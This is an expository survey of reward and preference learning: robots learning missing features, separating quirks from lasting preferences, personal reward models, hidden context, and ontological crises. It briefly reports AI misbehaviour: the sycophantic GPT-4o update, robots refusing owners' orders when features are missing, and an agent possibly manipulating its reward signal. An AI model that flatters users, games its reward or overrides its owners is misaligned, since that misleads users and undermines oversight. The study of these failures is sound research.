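Training minimises the loss

−Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s > s′) × P(s′ > s)]

The first sum covers every pair in which s comes before s′ in the same trace, and it pushes the feature's value down along the trace. The second sum covers pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces. It is smallest when both states in each pair have the same value, so it keeps the feature's strong and weak values consistent across traces.

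Comparing the states within each trace uses the person's time efficiently. A trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide more than 7,000 comparisons. The method allows for unsteady hands by treating each ordering as probable, not certain.

Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero, so the feature does not yet affect what the robot does. The robot then goes back to the push it could not explain, uses that push to update the weight, and plans a new path.

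### How well people can teach a feature

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach a real robot arm six features, including distance from a table, the angle of a cup and a preferred distance from a person. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. With ten traces, most learned features closely matched the true ones, and errors generally fell with more traces.

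They then compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The robot had two features and lacked a third. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. Paths planned with FERL's rewards were also better on average. Demonstrations have to show both which features matter and how to weigh them against each other, while traces isolate the missing feature.

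Non-experts could teach features too. Because of the pandemic, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught them by moving a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Rewards built on these features still outperformed the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had given those demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert also gave the corrections that set the new feature's weight, and the experimenters told participants which features to teach. The study therefore did not test whether an owner can identify what the robot lacks and then teach it. Some concepts, such as comfort, may be hard to show by moving the arm.

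*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that begin with no features. The extended method usually did better than learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) give the robot no predefined features, so it never has to decide whether one is missing. The robot trains several neural networks to score the person's demonstrations, corrections and preferred paths above slightly altered versions of them. This method learned more accurately than the ones they compared it with, particularly when the task was new or unexpected.

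### When the robot learns the wrong feature

A robot can detect that it lacks a feature and still learn a false one. In the FERL experiments, the robot described each state with 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects and 9 for the orientation of its hand. When the network received all 36 numbers, it sometimes relied on quantities that happened to change together during the traces. This made two learned features noticeably less accurate, the preferred distance from a person and the distance from a laptop that had moved since training.

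Bobu and colleagues therefore trained the network on positions alone or orientations alone in their main experiments. They also tried choosing between the two automatically, by training on half of the traces and checking which version better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse than before. For a feature involving two objects, cutting the input from 27 numbers to the 9 that mattered let the network learn details it had missed.

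Better data can remove some of these false explanations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person change the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If the person moves only the laptop until the robot's path becomes acceptable, the explanation can't be the arm's speed, its posture or its distance from the edge of the table, because those didn't change.

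In one of their tests, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the traces moved the arm, every method learned to avoid the original location of both objects. When the traces moved the laptop instead, a model that represented each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the true one. FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop, and two models based on networks of objects marked too large an area as dangerous.

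In another test, the robot had to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The network-based models came close to zero error for closed cups. This worked only because someone had already labelled each cup as open or closed, so the method combines known attributes into new features but does not discover the attributes. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people would edit a scene.

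### Asking about a feature the robot already has

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but too little evidence about how much it matters. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may forget about the laptop, and the robot may conclude that the laptop is unimportant. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person attended to it. The probability of a path is then proportional to

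exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations reveal nothing about θᵢ. A person who ignored the laptop by accident and one who doesn't care about it would produce the same data.

Their robot first uses a language model to remove features that are unlikely to matter for the task, since a person would have no reason to keep those steady even when paying attention to them. It then looks for remaining features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or did not attend to them. Finally, it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with four relevant features, these targeted requests usually improved the learned reward faster than requests about random features.

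Results with people were mixed. Twelve participants gave a real robot extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching it perform the task, or after it named the feature. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst possible paths, along with two other results.

| Before the extra demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
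|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot performed the task | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the difference in reward was significant. Much of that difference came from how the robot used the answers. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that the person had attended to it, so it gave that feature more influence when learning from the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant.

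Naming the feature changed what people demonstrated. Participants who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had wrong. But the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test what happens when its diagnosis is mistaken. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same kind of diagnosis to adjust the robot's prior and to direct people's attention when they compare two paths.

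These methods choose among features the robot already has. If the owner cares about tilt and the robot has no feature for it, the robot may ask a clear question about the laptop and get a useless answer. The robot therefore needs both checks. β for the whole model can fall when a feature is missing, and variation in a single feature may mean that the person hasn't yet shown what they want.

### Missing and superfluous features

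A designer can also give the robot extra features from the start, in case they turn out to matter. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how missing and superfluous features affect a robot that can refuse orders. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that does this optimally earns more reward than one that always obeys.

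The result changes when the robot lacks a feature. Suppose it can carry a cup in three ways, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on its two known features, and the owner orders the middle way. No choice of weights makes the middle way the single best option, because either the first or the third always does at least as well. So the robot will refuse the order no matter how often the owner repeats it.

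Suppose the robot also has a feature for keeping the cup level, and the three options score 0, 1 and 0 on it. If the owner cares only about that feature, the middle option is best and the order makes sense. Any order that some weighting already justified is still justified after a feature is added, because the robot can give the new feature a weight of zero.

Milli and colleagues found the same asymmetry in how robots behaved. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could leave their owners worse off than a robot that always obeyed would. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more, but still left their owners better off than a robot that always obeyed would. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who want a robot to err towards obedience should give it a more complex model.

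Milli and colleagues also use obedience to detect a missing feature. A robot that acts on the weights that best fit the orders so far should nearly always follow the first order, since a single order is easy to explain. If the robot is often about to refuse first orders, its features are probably inadequate, and it should become more obedient. This test is similar to looking for a low β, but Bobu and colleagues' robot responds by avoiding learning from the person, while Milli and colleagues' robot gives more weight to the person's orders.

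The two responses are compatible, because a robot can obey a correction without learning from it. When the owner pushes the cup away for no reason the robot can identify, the robot can keep the cup there for the rest of the trip, leave its weights unchanged and ask about the push afterwards. Obeying protects the owner if the push had a good reason, and leaving the weights unchanged protects the robot's model if it did not. This approach is less suitable when the person may be making a dangerous mistake, as in Milli and colleagues' example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

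For a robot that can refuse, a missing feature is usually worse than a superfluous one. But extra features cause problems that the obedience results do not measure. They make any single push easier to explain, so β becomes less useful for detecting features that are still missing, and the robot needs more varied corrections to find the right weights. A robot with 50 features might obey its owner's every push and still take months to discover that it lacks the feature the owner cares about.

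## Separating lasting preferences from quirks in human feedback

A robot that adds a feature whenever its owner objects will also learn the owner's moods, habits and mistakes. Idiosyncratic feedback reflects one person's quirk or one occasion and does not generalise to what people want. The robot can't tell from a single rating whether it is idiosyncratic, because an owner who presses the wrong button gives the same thumbs-down as one who means it.

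Suppose the robot hurries with the coffee, its motors whine, and the owner gives the trip a thumbs-down. The robot has no feature for noise. The owner may have pressed thumbs-down by mistake. The rating may also reflect a stable personal taste, such as an unusual sensitivity to high-pitched sounds, or context the robot can't see, such as a baby asleep in the next room. Or nearly everyone may dislike the whine, in which case the robot's model lacks a widely shared value.

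The robot can tell these apart by collecting repeat ratings, varying the circumstances and asking other people.

| Source of the thumbs-down | Same owner, same circumstances | Same owner, other circumstances | Other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rarely recurs | Rarely recurs | Rare |
| Personal taste | Recurs | Recurs | Uncommon |
| Hidden context | Recurs | Disappears | Common only in that context |
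| Missing shared value | Recurs | Recurs | Common |

Repeat ratings quickly rule out slips. Suppose 10 per cent of owners dislike the noise, and every owner presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. After one thumbs-down, the probability that this owner dislikes the noise is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

A second thumbs-down on a similar trip raises it to 0.98, assuming the errors in the two ratings are independent. If the owner was in a bad mood all morning, the robot learns little more from two ratings that morning than from one, so it should spread the repeats over several days.

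### Partial pooling

A few ratings from one person are unreliable, but an average over everyone ignores personal taste. Partial pooling combines the two by pulling each person's estimate towards the population average, less strongly as that person provides more data.

Suppose the robot wants to know on what share of noisy trips an owner would give a thumbs-down. Ratings from other households suggest that most owners' shares are near one half, which the robot represents with a Beta(10, 10) prior. This prior has the same effect as 20 imaginary ratings, ten of them dislikes:

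estimate = (10 + dislikes) / (20 + ratings)

An owner who dislikes 4 of 5 trips gets an estimate of 14/25, or 0.56. An owner who dislikes 40 of 50 gets 50/70, or 0.71. Both disliked 80 per cent of their trips, but the first estimate is lower because five ratings could easily be a run of bad luck.

How far the robot should pull an estimate depends on how much people differ, which it can learn from the other households.

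| Population prior | Standard deviation between people | Estimate after 4 dislikes in 5 | Estimate after 40 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

If owners are nearly all alike, even 50 ratings from one of them should not move the estimate far.

### Personal reward models

Developers of language models also have to decide whether a surprising rating reflects a lasting preference or a quirk. They commonly use human ratings to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A single reward model for everyone misses personal taste, while a separate one for each user has little data to learn from.

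*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) compared individual reward models, one for each user, with a single shared model. A language model wrote up to 30 versions of a text in a user's style, and a reward model picked one. Zhang and He measured quality by how closely the choice matched what the user had actually written. For product reviews, the individual models' scores correlated slightly better with quality on average (0.43 against 0.40). But for 25 per cent of users, the individual model gave almost every version the same score, which made it useless for choosing between them. The shared model never had this problem, and it chose better reviews overall.

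On 46 per cent of requests involving titles of scholarly papers, the shared model's scores went down as quality went up, and its choices were no better than random.

Zhang and He's remedy is a reward model that predicts both a score μ and a variance σ² for each text. With y as the true score, the main part of its training loss is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

When scores are hard to predict, the model can raise σ², which reduces their influence on μ and lets it treat an odd score as noise instead of fitting it. Of the methods tested, only this one and choosing with the true scores gave steadily better results as the number of versions grew. With 30 versions, the model closed 51 to 84 per cent of the gap to a perfect choice, depending on the task. The tests used only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories, so new users may benefit less.

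Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), one family's 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas. In *PersRM-R1*'s (2025) own tests, however, larger models consistently judged personal preferences better.

### Finding features in existing ratings

A developer can also look for the features behind ratings that people have already given. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises such ratings as principles in plain language. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead begin with a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns 32 features that describe how two responses differ, and uses about four of them for any given pair. A language model names each feature by looking at examples. A regression then estimates how the feature affects people's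 choices, after allowing for length:

log odds of choosing A over B = a + b × feature + c × difference in length

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. On average, the features improved on chance by 67 per cent as much as an ordinary reward model did. They also matched 60 per cent of the explanations raters had written for their choices, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

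Many preferences held only in some datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 percentage points, and visitors often voted for toxic content instead, but raters in HH-RLHF preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines these datasets therefore trains a model on contradictory preferences.

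A feature can also predict ratings without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the mentions of sustainability had little to do with what users had asked. The raters probably objected to the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

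The same data showed a clear difference in personal taste. Most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent had the opposite preference. Movva and colleagues used partial pooling to give each frequent rater a personal weight for this feature, with the overall weight as the prior. After 16 conversations per rater, this improved a standard measure of prediction by 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but it comes from changing only one weight. They chose formatting because personalising it carries little risk, whereas personalising political content could trap users in echo chambers.

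### Hidden context and the Borda count

A model of the responses alone would miss the context that produced the sustainability result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the sleeping baby, but also who gave the rating and what caused any mistakes.

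When people's choices depend on context that the learner can't see, standard preference learning provably combines those choices like votes in an election. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks each option by its Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose it over another option.

This can give a bad result. Suppose the robot can carry coffee at three speeds, and the owner compares two speeds at a time. A baby is asleep on 20 per cent of trips, but the robot doesn't know about the baby.

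| Speed | Value to owner, baby awake | Value to owner, baby asleep | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and noisy | 10 | −40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 9 | −20 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Slow and quiet | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.20 |

The owner prefers fast to both medium and slow whenever the baby is awake, which is on 80 per cent of trips, so fast has a Borda count (its average win rate against the other speeds) of 0.80. Medium beats slow on 80 per cent of trips but beats fast on only 20 per cent, so its Borda count is 0.50. The robot therefore ranks fast first and slow last, the reverse of their order by average value, because a comparison records which speed the owner prefers but not by how much.

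The theorem also applies when the context is a person's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. If hidden context instead adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, the Borda count generally gives the same order as average value. But no method can always recover the order by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

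In the coffee example, checking the fitted model against the owner's choices would show that something is wrong. The standard model predicts that the owner will choose fast over medium 73 per cent of the time and fast over slow 87 per cent, but the actual figure is 80 per cent for both. However, an owner who always prefers speed and presses the wrong button one time in five would produce the same 80 per cent. To tell the two explanations apart, the robot could ask for all three comparisons on the same trip. A sleeping baby would reverse all three answers on 20 per cent of trips, while independent slips would do so on only 0.8 per cent.

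Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. The share of variation that the visible features explain is then

r² = variance of average scores / (variance of average scores + average variance within options)

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which was which. A low r² suggests that a variable is missing but doesn't identify it.

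The distributions also let a developer be cautious by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. The standard reward model gave the harmful response the higher score on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The cautious version of one distributional model did so on 13 per cent, and was almost as accurate at judging helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update

Adding more raters doesn't help when they share a weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

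OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the ratings were probably one of several causes of the flattery.

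The usual tests did not detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery yet and went ahead with the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

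A liking for flattery would look like a shared value under the tests in the first table, because it recurs across people and occasions. To detect the problem, a developer needs other evidence, such as what users think of the advice a month later.

### Preferences and irrationality

Even people's later judgements may not show whether they want flattery or have a weakness for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot answer such questions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

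Suppose an owner always sends the robot away from the window. Three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Cups far from the window | Picks the best option |
| Cups near the window | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |

More observations cannot help us choose between the three explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra bits, and a fixed habit takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They expect any explanation that people would consider reasonable to be longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

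This last step is the weakest and is offered only as a conjecture. If people's brains do work with something like goals and plans, a reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since one could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally artificial ways, yet simplicity has served physicists well.

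Physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that the choice between two sets of preferences matters even when they predict the same behaviour. A robot that tries to satisfy the wrong set will bring the owner's cup to the wrong place. The replies don't rule out the reversed explanation, and a simplicity prior would leave it with substantial probability because it is nearly as simple as the original.

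Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried assuming that people are close to optimal and, separately, that the learner already knows what they want in some tasks. In simulations, learning the planner, meaning how a person chooses actions given what they want, could work better than assuming the wrong one. But errors in the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed this benefit.

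*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, and finds that a few actions often fit several combinations of these. But according to *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that wrongly assumes people are rational can end up with worse estimates of their preferences than it started with.

### Which errors about people are harmless

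Some mistakes in the model of the person do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner would infer from unlimited data. A learner with the wrong value of β, the coffee robot's measure of how closely a person's choices follow the reward, still ranks all courses of action correctly if the rest of the standard model is right. If people are more careful in some situations than in others, the learner may misrank some courses of action, but it still identifies the best one as long as people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation.

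Mistakes about how much people value the future are more serious. The standard model multiplies each later reward by a discount factor γ per step. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step doesn't change the person's behaviour, because over a whole sequence everything cancels except the term for the starting state. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't tell whether the reward includes such terms. If the true γ is 0.98, they no longer cancel, and about 0.01 × Φ remains at each step. Where Φ is 1,000, that amounts to 10 points, which could swamp a true reward of 1.

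Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all behaviour identically. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor γ, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same is true if it is even slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

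These are worst cases, and a typical error may do much less damage. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards, as a robot with only three features does, could avoid some of them. But the restricted set must include the true reward, and it won't if the robot lacks a concept that the true reward depends on.

### Is a held-out rater enough?

A natural test for a new feature is whether it helps predict the ratings of people whose feedback wasn't used to create it. A feature based on one owner's slip would fail this test. But a taste for flattery would pass, and the dislike of sustainability could too, since other raters in the same dataset saw the same kind of irrelevant answer. The held-out ratings should therefore come from different circumstances as well as different people.

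The test can also reject a real value that few people share. Suppose the robot's flashing light gives one owner in 50 a migraine. If the robot checks with 20 other owners chosen at random, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them has the problem. Wanting to avoid the light would then seem to be a quirk, although it matters a great deal to the people affected.

Partial pooling can suppress the same value. Suppose affected owners give a thumbs-down on 95 per cent of trips with the light on, and everyone else does so on 5 per cent, for an average of 6.8 per cent. If an owner has disliked ten trips out of ten, a Beta prior with that average and the weight of 50 ratings still gives an estimated dislike rate of only 22 per cent. A prior with two groups gives an 88 per cent probability that the owner is affected after two dislikes, and 99 per cent after three.

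The robot should therefore test separately whether a preference lasts and whether others share it. Later ratings from the same owner, on other days and in other rooms, can show that it lasts. Ratings from other people help set the default weight for everyone else. The robot can keep a feature for flashing lights with a weight near zero for most owners and a large weight for the few who need it. Learning separate weights takes more data than learning a single shared one.

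Even a lasting preference may be one that an agent shouldn't satisfy. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had preferred unsafe answers to refusals. A reward model trained on the changed data chose the safe answer in 46 per cent of test cases, up from 9 per cent (random guessing would score 25 per cent). Its other abilities did not get worse. The researchers had to judge that these preferences should not guide the model, because the votes consistently favoured the unsafe answers.

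## What happens to an agent's goals when its ontology grows

Once an agent has decided which preferences to serve, it has to express them in terms of its model's variables. A utility function does this by giving a number to each state of the world the model can describe, with higher numbers for better states. If the agent later replaces those variables, the numbers may no longer correspond to any state in its new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

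Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function refers to atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can then predict the world better, but it no longer knows which states it wants.

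An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility also has to revise its probabilities. Later observations can't correct a poor choice of value the way they can correct a poor choice of probability, because a utility function makes no predictions to test.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's solution is to find a map from the new model's states to the old ones and look up each new state's value through the map. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The map φ assigns to every new state a probability distribution over old states, so that

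new utility of state j = Σ φ(old state i | new state j) × old utility of state i

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The agent therefore minimises

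Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence added up over all starting states.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

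| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square of four, the map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The map bases these values on how the squares behave, but whether the middle square should be worth half as much depends on the goal.

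De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old squares, which return to themselves at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28 per cent of the time because nothing in the old model corresponds to it.

The procedure has other limits, most of which de Blanc acknowledges. It is ad hoc, it takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. It also ignores the labels on states and uses only their structure. If two rooms have exactly the same role in the old model but the agent values only one, swapping them leaves the minimised quantity unchanged, so the procedure can't determine which new room should inherit the value.

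### Why a fixed ontology does not settle the matter

An agent with a prior as broad as Solomonoff's might never have an ontological crisis, because it starts with programs for both classical and quantum physics. If its utility function gives a value to every outcome under every program, that function still applies when the agent comes to favour quantum physics.

The designer then has to write a utility function that picks out the right things in every program, including those that describe undiscovered physics. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) shows how this can fail. Programmers want a system to make diamond, so they label training examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. The system later adopts a nuclear model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool no longer finds any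 carbon.

Suppose the system now gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9999 per cent and the old atomic model one in a million. Plan A would make a thousand diamonds if the nuclear model is right and none otherwise. Plan B would make one diamond only if the atomic model is right. The tool finds no diamonds in the nuclear model, so plan A scores zero and plan B scores 0.000001. The system therefore chooses plan B, even though the system is almost certain that plan B will produce nothing.

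Soares wants the system to work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers meant, and calls this problem ontology identification. It also makes it hard to find out what a predictive model knows. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a model that could predict a future that looks good but is bad. The report proposes a series of ways to train the model to reveal that such a future is bad, and looks for a case that defeats each one. The last of these cases is ontology identification, which none of the proposals handles.

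Another way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of observations, since an agent's sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it that the agent might manipulate.

### Refinement and restructuring

In a refinement, an old category splits into several new ones, and each new state still belongs to exactly one old category. For example, someone who had treated all gases alike might learn to distinguish nitrogen from oxygen. In a restructuring, some old categories have no counterpart in the new ontology. A medical robot whose goal was to keep a patient's four humours in balance could not pursue that goal after learning modern physiology, because the humours don't exist. It would have to work out what the balance was meant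 to achieve, and perhaps pursue the patient's health instead.

In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a range of cases. At one end, a car is painted a new colour and is obviously still a car. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what anyone should do. Many cases fall between these.

Even a refinement can leave a goal undefined. Suppose a household robot is meant to keep its owner from being lonely, and gets 10 points for each evening on which its "person present" variable is true. It then learns to distinguish a living person from a lifelike recording on a large screen. If every visitor so far was alive, the robot's past scores are consistent both with a utility function that gives 10 points for a living person and 0 for a recording, and with one that gives 10 for either.

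Infinitely many functions fit the robot's past experience. The robot may have recognised visitors by a face, a voice and body heat, which always came together. Any division of the 10 points among these three signals gives the same total for every past visitor. A recording has a face and a voice but no body heat, so it could be worth anything from 0 to 10. More evenings with living visitors would not narrow this range, because the three signals would still come together.

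De Blanc's procedure would usually choose 10 for both the recording and the person. If they look alike and respond alike to the robot's actions, the map sends both to "person present", and they inherit its value. This is a reasonable default for many distinctions, such as whether the visitor is wearing a hat. But it assumes that a difference doesn't matter because the robot couldn't see it before.

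### Asking people about the ambiguity

The robot could ask its owner whether recordings count. Suppose it can invite a neighbour, who will come with probability 0.7, or play a recording, and it considers the two utility functions equally likely. The invitation is worth 7 points under either function. The recording is worth 10 or 0, an average of 5. If the robot asks first, it will play the recording when recordings count and invite the neighbour when they don't, for an average of 8.5. The answer is therefore worth up to 1.5 points, and the robot should ask if bothering its owner would lose fewer points than that.

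Soares wants a learning system to find such questions itself by looking for dimensions along which its training data provide no information. Taylor et al. (2016) call this problem inductive ambiguity identification and list it first among eight research topics.

Training data leave almost every dimension unexplored. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. Long after the programmers have lost interest, it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains. The question about brains is obviously the important one to a person, but nothing in the data sets it apart from the other two.

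The robot could rank its questions by the expected value of the answers, as in the calculation above. To do that, it needs the probability that each distinction matters to people, which it can't get by counting what its record omits. Soares suggests that a system with a detailed model of its operators might already have the information it needs, but designing it to use that information correctly is another unsolved problem.

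### Acting cautiously where concepts come apart

Armstrong calls it model splintering when a better model leaves an old concept or goal poorly defined. A reward function splinters when several natural extensions of it agree on the situations the old model covered but disagree on new ones. Adding variables doesn't always cause splintering. For example, if face, voice and body heat continue to occur together, every way of dividing the reward among them still leads to the same action.

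Where the extensions disagree, the agent can choose the option whose worst value is highest. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that recordings count, the recording has an expected value of 8 and the invitation only 7. But the recording's worst value is 0, so a cautious robot would invite the neighbour. That choice protects the owner in case the robot's probabilities are wrong, though it scores one point lower on average if they are right.

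The effect of caution depends on which extensions the agent considers. A function that gives 10 points to every living visitor until tomorrow, and none afterwards, also agrees with the whole record. If the robot considered that function, the worst value of every option tomorrow would be 0, and caution would not help it choose between them. The robot therefore has to exclude unnatural extensions, usually by some measure of simplicity, and different measures can exclude different extensions.

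A related idea is to penalise situations whose features would have been improbable in the training environment. This would discourage the robot from replacing visitors with screens. But applied strictly, it would also penalise anything new, including any date after the end of training, so someone has to decide which features may change.

An agent also has to notice the split before it can ask about it or act cautiously. A robot that cannot sense body heat or otherwise tell a person from a recording would not know there was anything to ask about.

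### Concepts that survive translation

An agent's goals would be easier to preserve if designers could state them in concepts that any good later model would also contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this is possible. A latent variable is not observed directly, but a model uses it to explain observations. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers.

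Her variable Λ must satisfy two conditions:

mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known

redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being one. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of two well-separated regions provide almost no further information about each other.

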